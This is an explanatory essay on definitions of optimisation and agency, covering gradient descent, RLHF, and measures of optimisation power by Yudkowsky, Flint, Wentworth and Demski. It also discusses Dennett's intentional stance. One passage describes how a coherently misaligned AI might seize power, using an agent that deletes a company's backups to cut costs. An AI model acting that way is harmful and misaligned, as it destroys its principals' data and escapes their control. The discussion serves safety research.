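# Is AI an optimisation process, and is the world solving a problem?

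## The two questions and the terms they use

Optimisation is the search for the best option among many, by some measure. Engineers optimise the shape of a wing for low drag, and airlines optimise timetables for cost. Artificial intelligence (AI) relies on optimisation so heavily that some researchers treat AI as a kind of optimisation. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page by a group that studies the theory of agents, states that AI is a type of optimising process, but also acknowledges that researchers do not agree on what optimisation is. The first question is whether AI is fundamentally optimisation. The second is whether evolution, or the universe as a whole, is solving a problem of its own.

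People ask the two questions together because a short argument seems to connect them. If intelligence is a kind of optimisation, and the world produced intelligence in animals and then in people, the world may have been optimising too. The argument needs the further premise that only an optimising process can produce an optimiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on the site Read the Sequences. He counts both intelligence and natural selection as special cases of optimisation because both hit very small targets in very large spaces of possibilities. For example, car parts put together at random would almost never make something that travels. On his account, natural selection is an accidental optimiser that started in a tidal pool. He calls this description an approximation,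 because neither evolution nor human beings have consistent preferences.

The way scientists ordinarily talk makes the step even easier. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape within milliseconds, and AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts such shapes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis, who heads the company, remarks that "somehow physics solves this problem", which his own field has now solved by computation. The biologists who wanted to know the shapes certainly had a problem. The question about nature, in this case, is whether the protein or physics had one too. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Hassabis stretches the language further, saying that cells, mountains and planetary orbits all have stable structure that "evolved and survived over time", although mountains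 and orbits do not reproduce.

### What an optimisation problem is

Someone has ten errands to run in town on a Saturday and wants to walk as little as possible. Each possible order of the ten stops is a candidate. The objective function is the rule that gives each order a number, here the total distance walked. The objective function and the set of candidates together make an optimisation problem. If the post office closes at noon, that is a constraint, which rules out every order that reaches the post office too late.

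TeachBooks' *Formal definition*, a page from an online textbook, gives the same definition in symbols. Given a function *f* from a set *A* to the real numbers, minimisation means finding an element *x*₀ of *A* such that *f*(*x*₀) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *A*. Maximisation reverses the inequality. The function is called a loss or cost function when people want it small, a utility or fitness function when they want it large, and in some fields an energy function. Because economics, biology and physics share this mathematics, results from one can be used in another, but it is also easy to carry a claim about one field into another without noticing. The definition applies to any such function and any set, whether or not anybody wants the answer.

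Search is any procedure for looking through the candidates. A computer can measure all 3,628,800 possible orders of ten errands. Twenty errands have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take about 77,000 years to measure at a million a second, so people use faster methods. One is to start from any order, swap two stops, keep the swap if it shortens the walk, and repeat until no swap helps. The result is a local optimum, which is at least as good as its neighbours, the orders one swap away. It may still be far from the global optimum, which is at least as good as every other candidate. For example, the walk might visit the north of town before the south, and only moving five stops at once would improve it.

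Being optimised is also different from being optimal. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Optimization* (2008) with a Toyota Corolla. The Corolla is not optimal, because some possible cars made of the same atoms would be faster, safer and more fuel-efficient. But it is heavily optimised, because almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a car.

### How AI systems are made

Nearly all leading AI systems rest on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Numbers go in at one end, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph; each layer combines the numbers it receives and passes the results on; and numbers come out at the other end, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. Adjustable numbers, the weights, fix how strongly each part of a layer affects the next, and nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from weights that are more or less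 random and from a loss function, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Calculus then supplies the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way, and repeats:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Suppose a toy network has one weight *w* and the loss (*w* − 3)², whose gradient is 2(*w* − 3). If *w* starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the gradient is −6, so *w* moves to 0.6. There the gradient is −4.8, so *w* moves to 1.08, and it continues towards 3, where the loss is zero. Training a real network does this with billions of weights at once. The candidates are all possible settings of the weights, and gradient descent searches locally among them, with no general guarantee of finding the global optimum.

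Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can give the right answer at each step but somebody can score how things went. Picture a program in a maze that gets a score of −1 for every step until it reaches the exit. Each such score is a reward. The program's policy is the rule that gives, for each position, the probability of each move. Training adjusts the policy to make this quantity large on average:

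*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Learning from rewards raises two difficulties that plain prediction does not. A wrong turn at the third step may not reduce the reward until the fortieth, so the training has to identify which move was responsible. The program also has to try moves that look bad, or it will miss any short cut they lead to. In the mathematics, a reward is only a number used to calculate how to change the policy, though the word suggests something the program enjoys or wants. Some researchers hold the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that rewards of this kind can express any goal.

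A language model uses both methods. It is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pre-training, developers run it over an enormous body of text and use gradient descent to improve its predictions. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one in four, the loss is 2 bits; if it was one in two, the loss is 1 bit. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

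*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of the theory of deep learning, distinguishes two kinds of training target: a curated answer in supervised fine-tuning, and a ranking of possible answers in preference optimisation. The best-known form of preference optimisation is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) sets out the usual steps. People rank outputs of the language model. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings and give any text a single score. Then the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the language model's weights. A penalty for moving the language model too far from an earlier version keeps its text recognisable as language. A later method,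 direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model directly from the rankings, without a separate reward model.

Mathematics and programming allow a stricter test, since a program can compare an answer with the known result or run the code. According to Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, reinforcement learning with such checkable rewards has driven much of the recent gain in reasoning, but no checker of that sort can grade an essay. They also argue that a single score is unsuited to measuring open-ended quality, partly because preferences can be circular. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no objective function can represent their preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Yudkowsky, in *Optimization*, notes that gene variants can beat one another in the same circular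 pattern. He says that while a population goes round such a circle, one cannot interpret it as optimising.

### Four things that "AI" can name

Whether AI is an optimisation process depends on what "AI" means, and people ordinarily use the term for at least four things.

"AI" can mean the research field, in which people pick tasks, invent methods, publish scores and abandon methods that score badly. The question is then whether progress in AI consists of turning tasks into objectives and raising the scores, or whether the scores only measure progress that has other causes.

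"AI" can mean the training process. In that sense, AI is an optimisation process almost by definition, because training adjusts weights to improve a score. Bengio and colleagues matter-of-factly describe training this way.

"AI" can mean the trained model. A search produced the model's weights, but the model does not necessarily search for anything when it runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that before reinforcement learning, language models are not optimisers but dynamical systems, meaning that a rule takes them from one state to the next. On this view, developers have to train a model to act as an optimiser, which is a separate task from training it to pursue the goals they intend.

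Finally, "AI" can mean an agent. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settles on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. In a programming agent, for example, the model proposes a change to some code, ordinary software makes the change and runs the tests, and the results go back into the model's input. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some products another model sets it. The loop matters for whether AI is an optimisation process because a model that does nothing like search when it runs once could still be part of a larger system that tries, checks and tries again until it reaches a target.

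A lot of disagreement on this subject seems to come from people using "AI" to mean different things. Someone who says that AI is "just optimisation" may be right about training but wrong about the trained model, or right about an agent on a given task but wrong about the field.

### Processes with an end and processes without one

A maze is finished when someone reaches the exit. Anyone who knows the maze can say how far a position is from the exit and which of two routes is shorter. The possible routes exist before the search begins. Willison's agents are at least partly like this, because he reads "to achieve a goal" as implying a stopping condition.

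An open-ended process keeps producing new and learnable things without a fixed end state. The history of music is an example. Nobody can name the state at which music would be complete, and it would be odd to say that the string quartet brought it nearer. A list of all possible pieces drawn up in 1600 would have left out anything for the electric guitar. Standards change too, because listeners learn what to like partly from the music they have heard. Individual musicians do have fixed goals. A composer may need to write forty minutes of music for a particular orchestra by March, and can succeed or fail at that. So a process can contain many small optimisation problems without being one as a whole.

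Much of this report depends on which of these descriptions fits. Evolution has produced eyes and wings, which look like solutions to problems, but it has also continued for billions of years with no apparent end. Some AI researchers now build algorithms meant to keep producing new things, as musicians have throughout history, rather than to reach a fixed goal such as the exit of a maze.

### What an answer would change

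For AI, the answer affects how we should expect advanced systems to fail. According to Hägele and colleagues, a system that coherently optimises for the wrong goal will make mistakes that point in one direction, and might take steps such as seizing power because they help with almost any aim. The failures of a system that does not optimise coherently will be more like industrial accidents. Imagine an agent whose job is to cut a company's computing bill. A coherent agent deletes the backups every time, because that is cheapest. An incoherent one makes a different mistake on each run, and running the task again often fixes the problem. Hägele and colleagues argue that if accidents are more likely, research on flawed objectives and on systems that exploit them becomes relatively more important.

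The question about nature is whether anyone can infer a purpose from the world, and perhaps take guidance from it. Explaining things by the purposes they serve is called teleology, and one current version bears directly on AI policy. Effective accelerationism is a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. He claims that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and disperses it, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all instances of this. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" and opposes attempts to slow AI down.

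The argument moves from physics to a purpose, and then from that purpose to a policy. It fails at the first step if nature has no purpose. Even if nature has one, the policy still needs a reason why people should serve it, and a reader raises this objection in a comment below the notes. If a doctor refused to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil, you would look for another doctor, even if the chemistry were entirely right.

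## What makes a process an optimiser

An optimisation problem is a function and a set of candidates, but a definition of an optimiser has to cover processes, such as a program running, a tree growing or a crew building a house. Several AI safety researchers have tried to write one. John Wentworth, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, picks out two earlier attempts, by Yudkowsky and Alex Flint, and adds his own.

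### How small a target

Yudkowsky's proposal, from 2008, starts with a ranking of all the outcomes from worst to best. Take the outcome that the process achieved, count the outcomes that are at least as good, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

If you rank eight flats and end up in the second best, two of the eight are at least as good as yours, counting your own, so the score is 2 bits. The best flat would score 3 bits and the worst 0, and each extra bit halves the share of options that are at least as good as the one chosen. *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a solution that would take a million random tries to match, which scores 19.9 bits.

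Counting works only if the outcomes are finite in number and equally likely. Otherwise, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains, one can use the probability that the outcome would have been at least as good if nobody had tried. For example, someone who wants heads and throws three coins has a one-in-eight chance of three heads, so three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score only 1 bit, because half of all throws do at least that well. Even a random pick from a very large number of outcomes scores about 1.4 bits on average. But the chance of scoring 20 bits by luck is less than one in a million, so a score that high is strong evidence of an optimiser, provided that nobody chose the ranking after seeing the result.

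The default probability is hard to define. Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The default in this case is a driver who turns at random at every junction. Abram Demski, another researcher, objects to this in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures* (2023). The passenger doesn't believe that his friend turns at random, so to get the default he has to remove the friend's competence from his model of the world and leave everything else unchanged. Demski suspects that any general method for doing this would require already knowing where the agent is. If so, we can only use the measure to check agents that we have already found.

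A coin that always lands heads is a different problem, because nobody would say that it wants to. Yudkowsky therefore adds a test. We should call something an optimiser only if describing it in terms of aims predicts better than any simpler description, by enough to make up for the guesswork about what the aims are. The friend passes, since we can predict his destination but not his route. The coin fails, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well. The answer therefore depends on the observer, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complains that to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimiser. Another commenter replies that the score measures how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, and learning more about the friend doesn't change that. This seems right about the score, but the test still depends on the observer, since someone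 who could follow every neuron would never need to apply it.

### Recovery from a disturbance

In 2020, Flint defined an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and that still gets there if it is disturbed on the way. An example is a building crew shut into a site with food, timber and a blueprint. The crew will end up with a house whether the timber starts in one pile or ten, and if an intruder knocks down a wall at night, the crew will rebuild it in the morning. Flint treats the crew, the timber and the site together as the system, so nothing outside it does the optimising.

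His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)², which has the gradient 4*x*(*x*² − 2). Start at *x* = 1 with a step size of 0.05. The gradient there is −4, so the first step goes to 1.2, and the estimates run:

1 → 1.2 → 1.334 → 1.393 → 1.410 → 1.413 → …

Near the end, each step removes about four fifths of the remaining error. Now suppose that someone pauses the program at 1.334, overwrites the estimate with 0.5, and lets it run on:

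0.5 → 0.675 → 0.883 → 1.099 → 1.273 → 1.370 → 1.404 → …

The program needs a few more steps but still approaches √2, or about 1.41421. Most software doesn't recover this way. If you overwrote a variable in a web server while it was answering a request, you would probably get the wrong page or a crash.

Flint's claim that the initial guess can be any number is too strong, because the function has a second minimum at −√2, whose square is also 2. A negative estimate generally leads to −√2, and an estimate of 0 stays at 0 because the gradient there is zero. Some positive estimates also fail. If the intruder types 3, the gradient is 84 and the next estimate is −1.2, from which the program settles on −√2. If he types 4, the next two estimates are −7.2 and about 64.6, and their size keeps growing without limit.

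We could repair the example by putting both roots in the target set, but the program would then no longer compute what people ordinarily mean by the square root of two. Or we could restrict the basin to the numbers between 0 and about 2.65, since the program reaches √2 from all of them at this step size. Either way, we have to specify the basin and the target before we can apply the definition.

Flint also describes how optimising systems differ. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car will still reach its destination if you move it to another street, but not if you scramble its memory. Duality is how cleanly one can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on. This is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree, where no one part grows the rest. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can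 give the system a new target without making it optimise less well. Altering a few memory cells makes the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change to a ball makes it roll anywhere except the bottom of its valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would take the same genetic change in every cell.

Under this definition, some AI does not optimise. A neural network that runs once to identify a face has no target that it returns to, and Flint classes it as an AI system but not an optimising system.

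Physics poses a problem for the whole approach, because disorder in a closed box increases overall. The number of ways to arrange the atoms does not shrink as the house goes up or as a mushroom grows, so in that sense no closed system ever moves into a smaller set of states. Yudkowsky's account suggests counting only the variables that the ranking is about. If you force on a switch that could have been either on or off, you remove one bit of disorder from the switch and must put at least as much somewhere else, for example into waste heat, but nobody ranks the outcomes by heat. A related problem is that the crew, the house and the box will all decay eventually. Flint suggests assuming an outside power supply or setting a time limit.

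### Making the world easier to describe

Wentworth's definition of optimisation comes from coding theory. A good code gives short descriptions to common things, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. If a model assigns probability *p* to a state of the world, the best code for that model describes the state in −log₂ *p* bits. By this definition, a process optimises if it changes the world so that a particular model's code describes it in fewer bits on average.

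Wentworth shows that any utility function can be turned into a probability model, so that maximising expected utility is the same task as minimising expected description length under that model. For example, suppose a utility function gives a finished house 3, a half-built house 1 and a pile of timber 0. Raising 2 to the power of each number and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. A code based on these probabilities needs 0.46 bits to describe the finished house, 2.46 for the half-built one and 3.46 for the timber, so a crew that turns the timber into a house shortens the description by 3 bits. A reader's summary below Wentworth's post adds that the world must have finitely many states. With infinitely many, the probabilities may not add up to 1.

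But the number of bits depends on the scale chosen for the utilities, which is arbitrary. Only the relative differences between utilities matter to anyone's choices, so we could just as well write the crew's utilities as 6, 2 and 0, much as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The probabilities then become 64/69, 4/69 and 1/69, and the same house now saves 6 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the bits just restate the original utilities and can't show how much optimisation has taken place.

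Wentworth's account may be more useful for what it implies about goals. The average description length splits into two parts, neither of which is ever negative:

average bits = unpredictability of the actual world + distance of the actual world from the model

"Distance" here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If total unpredictability is fixed, maximising utility means making the world resemble the model. So every goal can be written as a description of how the world should look, which gives more information than a ranking alone.

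### Selection and control

The definitions so far treat searching through candidates and steering along a path as the same kind of process. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues for separating them. Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs. The method can evaluate any candidate, go back, and output only the best. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path, corrects its course using its sensors, and cannot undo a wrong turn. *Control vs Selection* illustrates selection as a device that could teleport you to any point in space and back until you had found the target.

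The difference matters for Yudkowsky's measure. With selection, the set of candidates is explicit, so we can compare the output with a random member of the set. The missile takes only one path. To measure how small a target it hit, we have to decide which other paths it could have taken, what an unguided missile would have done, and what the target was, since the missile need not contain a description of it.

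Demski ranks some controllers by how much they seem like agents. A bottle cap has no sensors and nothing to act with. A thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no target written down in it. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, but it probably calculates its course from a formula rather than by searching. A chess program controls a game in which every move counts, and it chooses each move by searching through thousands that it will never play. Putting a search inside the controller is the best known way to build a powerful one.

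A search of this kind is only as good as its model. A navigation program may find the shortest route on its map, and so do well at selection, but do badly at control because the route crosses a bridge that closed last year. A search can also produce a controller. For example, natural selection produced plants, and training in a simulator can produce a neural network that steers a robot.

Demski tries to draw a sharper line between selection and control but does not succeed. One proposal is that selection is offline, so only the final result matters, while control is online, so every choice has consequences. This works for a gambler choosing among slot machines, who has to keep playing to learn which machine pays best but loses money on the bad ones. It does not work well for natural selection, which Demski regards as selection even though every generation has to live with the results. He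 ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, but admits he is still somewhat confused. The distinction still matters in practice, because some researchers who look for mesa-optimisers, trained models that search for whatever scores well on an objective of their own, count only selection. Demski thinks this leaves out control processes as powerful as plants.

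### Balls, satellites, trees, bottle caps and livers

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever you put it, and does so again if you push it. Flint counts this as a weak optimising system because it recovers from pushes but from few other disturbances. If you add a robot built to move the ball to the bottom, the ball can get past a fence too, but a loose wire in the robot can now make the system fail. The score on Yudkowsky's measure depends on the default. Reaching the bottom scores 10 bits if the ball could equally well have been at any of 1,024 spots, but zero if the default takes gravity into account. The ball isn't an optimiser by his further test, since gravity is the simpler explanation.

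Billiard balls on a table also come to rest, but if you nudge one while they are moving, they come to rest somewhere else, so Flint does not count them as an optimiser. They would get an enormous score if you wrote a ranking afterwards with their final arrangement at the top. But you could do the same for any process by declaring whatever happened to be the goal, and the description gets no shorter, because stating the ranking takes as long as stating the arrangement.

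Flint does not count a satellite in orbit as an optimising system either, because a nudge moves it into a new orbit, where it stays. But he also gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that loops through a set of target states. The exclusion fits his definition better, because nothing pulls the satellite back to its old orbit.

The definitions agree best on trees. A tree grows to full size from a seed or sapling and can often grow back after someone cuts through the trunk, which makes it robust in Flint's sense. It scores very highly on Yudkowsky's measure when compared with a random arrangement of the same atoms, and it is a good controller in Demski's terms, although it has no mind and no explicit goal.

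Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, wants a definition that would let people tell from a program's code, before anyone runs it, whether it is an optimiser. Otherwise, someone might train a program to control something and not realise that the program had itself started to optimise, perhaps for the wrong thing. His two counterexamples are aimed at any definition on which a system optimises any quantity that would be much lower without it. In one, which he credits to Demski, a bottle cap would count as optimising for water in the bottle, because water stays in much more reliably with the cap on. Filan thinks that the cap is just a rigid object, and that the optimiser was whoever designed it.

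Yudkowsky can agree that a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of it. Flint's reason is different. The target set and the basin both contain all the states with the water inside, so nothing moves from a larger set into a smaller one. A drop of water put outside the bottle doesn't go back in. One commenter on Filan's post imagines a superintelligent bottle cap with its own factory, which would keep the water in against people determined to get it out, whereas an ordinary cap works only until somebody unscrews it.

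Flint's reason for excluding the cap also excludes a machine that guards a chess position but stops once anyone has moved a piece. The machine's target set and basin are the same, yet it may be extremely good at stopping people from moving the pieces. Flint could reply that the system should include the room. The system then has many states in which a hand is reaching for the board, and the machine turns them into states with no hand near the board.

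Filan's other example is his liver. It seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance, and better to say that it removes toxins and makes proteins. But without it he would be dead, which would be bad for his bank balance, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. The reply about rigid objects doesn't work here, because a liver is too complicated. Flint answers that Filan and the economy around him together form an optimising system for his money, and that asking which part does the optimising is a mistake, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

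It seems too hasty to dismiss the question of which part of a system does the optimising. Even Flint can answer it in the case of a robot and a vase, and an engineer with a dangerous program wants to know which part to switch off. One commenter suggested to Filan that the bottle cap and the liver are merely downstream of optimisers (the designer and evolution). Filan replied that, on the commenter's definition of "downstream", the Earth's crust would be downstream of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns.

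### Objections to measuring by recovery or by bits

Algebra can solve some problems without any search. With the toy network's loss, (*w* − 3)², a program can set the gradient to zero and solve for *w* = 3 instead of using gradient descent. Such a program seems to be an optimiser, but it has no series of estimates that could recover from a disturbance, so changing a number halfway through makes the answer wrong. A defender of Flint could reply that the computer can start with almost anything in its memory and still end with the right answer there. That gives Flint a basin and a target, but no recovery unless another program detects the error and reruns the calculation. Yudkowsky's measure handles this case easily because it compares only the outcome with the alternatives.

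Describing a system differently can also inflate its score. Adding twenty switches to the description of any optimising system, along with a rule that turns them all off after the first step, makes the basin about a million times larger. The target stays the same size, and the system does nothing more impressive than before. Requiring the simplest description that fits would remove the switches, but people can still disagree about which description is simplest. The requirement also doesn't help with a program whose whole job is to set a variable to zero.

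A high score can be easy to get. Suppose the goal is a string of 10 million bits in which no two neighbouring bits are the same. Only two strings qualify, one starting with 0 and one with 1, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can produce it. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so that goal scores lower, although writing the song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy because people see the pattern at once. If you could only submit whole strings and be told "right" or "wrong", the alternating string would be harder to find than a song. He means optimisation power to be a basic quantity, which a measure of impressiveness would have to combine with facts about how people think.

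A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* makes a similar objection with two programs. One is given *x* and *z* and has to find a *y* such that *x* + *y* = *z*, which only takes subtraction. The other has to find values that make a logical formula true, and no known method does this quickly in every case. If the problems are chosen so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either one, the two programs get the same score. So the score measures how rare success is, and is a poor guide to the ability needed to achieve it.

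The formula also leaves out effort. A program that tries every possibility will always find the best one and get the highest score. A reply in the same discussion is that effort counts indirectly, because if somebody is going to smash the computer in a year, a program that needs a thousand years will achieve nothing and score nothing. This is fair, but it means the score measures a program together with its hardware, deadline and surroundings. For example, someone who happens to know the password to an abandoned fortune can achieve things that Einstein could not, without being cleverer than him.

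### Attempts at a better measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* presents information theory as a reason to hope that optimisation can be measured. People spoke of information as loosely as they now speak of optimisation until Claude Shannon showed how to measure it in bits. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, also in bits, doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another. In one example from *Optimisation Measures*, three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average.

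*Optimisation Measures* then lists six conditions that a measure based on utility should meet. For example, rescaling the utilities should make no difference, more expected utility should mean a higher score, and the score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its outcomes. Any measure that meets all six is just expected utility with a particular choice of zero and scale, so it adds no new information.

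Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the condition about averages. An action's score is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the action did. Someone who changes the world drastically for a small gain therefore gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 75% scores about 0.2 bits. Oddly, guaranteeing the good outcome scores infinitely many bits. A commenter questions whether a better result should always mean a higher score, since it may be harder to get away with an armed robbery than to earn more money in a menial job.

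Alex Altair, who wrote Dovetail's reference pages, first tried to define optimisation through the rate at which expected utility rises, but adding a constant to every utility changed the answer. In his later drafts he drops utility and says that a system optimises when its state moves up an ordering. This allows for goals with no final target, such as always having more money. The amount of optimisation is the difference between Yudkowsky's scores for the starting and ending states, so going from two heads to three in the coin example is worth 2 bits. On this view, only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles. If the outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best, the ordering alone doesn't determine whether a 70% chance of D and a 30% chance of B is better than a 60% chance of E and a 40% chance of A.

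Altair's definition is broad enough to include balls in valleys. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts this and treats agents, a narrower class, as the interesting case. It also states that no formal definition is generally accepted, and that people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it. It still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case. In *About this wiki*, Altair presents such statements as his group's opinions, in a field with few claims that most researchers would accept as they stand.

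Filan later wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found the definition his post asked for, one that would let people identify an optimiser from its inner workings. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* still lists as an open question how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an optimiser.

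## When a process has a goal or a problem of its own

If a process had a goal whenever its behaviour maximised some function, everything would have a goal. For example, we can define a function that gives the value 1 to a rock's actual history, from the day it breaks off a cliff to the day it wears away to sand, and 0 to every other possible history. The rock maximises this function because its history gets the highest possible value. We can define a similar function for a river or a person asleep, so we learn nothing about a process from the fact that it maximises some function unless we add a further requirement.

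Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a version that also covers what a system would have done in other circumstances. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is an action, let

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step, and any system that behaved differently would score less. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A". Both maximise utility perfectly, though neither seems to want anything. He was answering a common argument that advanced AI will pursue goals because it will look to us as if it maximises expected utility. It will look that way because an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept trades that leave it worse off, which a very intelligent agent would avoid. Shah accepts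 that such an agent will look like a maximiser, but the twitching robot does too, so looking like one doesn't show that a system pursues goals.

The trick needs a function of whole histories. Suppose Tom pays a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for cherries, and a third to swap the cherries for the original banana. His preferences are circular, so no function of what he owns can explain these trades unless he prefers having less money. A function of histories can easily explain them by giving a high value to making exactly these trades. We could forbid functions of histories, but Shah notes that functions of single moments can't capture everything we care about. For example, you may care whether you won a race fairly, which depends on more than who is on the podium.

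Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that consistency still pushes agents towards having goals, in the sense of consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but asks whether a maximiser is a good model of the system, not merely a possible one. A maximiser is a terrible model of the rock because the function it would maximise, like the made-up ranking for the billiard balls, is no shorter than the history it describes.

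### Goals as a way to predict

As Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, whether or not it really has beliefs. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance, and *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his description of it. You assume the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. When you play against a chess program, this is a far easier way to predict its moves than following the electric currents (the physical stance) or tracing the program line by line (the design stance). Even a beginner can predict that a good program won't leave its queen where a pawn can take it for nothing.

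Dennett imagines someone who treats a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This always correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could already predict that without attributing beliefs and wants to it. Attributing a goal to a rock is unnecessary for the same reason.

As with Yudkowsky's test, goals may then depend on how much the observer knows. Dennett answers this worry with a story about Martians who can calculate every movement of a human body. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares, they correctly predict each movement of his fingers as he dials. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a pattern that is really there.

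Dennett also accepts a thermostat as a very simple intentional system, which seems too generous. On this reading, the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, responds with what he calls the unity condition, under which a goal should unite facts that a mechanical account leaves unconnected. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to all these behaviours but absent from the animal's others. A simple thermostat fails the condition because one fact, that a strip of metal bends as it cools, explains everything it does.

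### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by how it responds to its inputs and an agent by what it optimises, and ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> ÷ (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

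Here *M*<sub>g</sub> is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals an agent might have, with more weight on the more plausible goals. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same kind of average over mechanical rules. The calculation allows for agents that sometimes pick a wrong action.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device picks its next move using only its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 12 in a million under the agent model and about 13 in a billion under the device model, so

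P(agent | behaviour) ≈ 0.000012 ÷ (0.000012 + 0.000000013) ≈ 0.999

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device model by hundreds of millions to one. On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The odds still favoured the agent model by nearly 100,000 to one, because a simple reactive rule would rarely reach that balloon.

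The results depend on which agents and devices the observer allows. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agents with a fixed goal explained this worse than devices did, but agents that occasionally switch goals explained it much better. In another run the triangle followed the walls, and devices explained this much better than agents did. But "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals, so the experiment never compared an agent with that goal to a device that follows walls. The formula gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device. Neither model explained the movement well, but the formula assumes that the triangle must be either an agent or a device.

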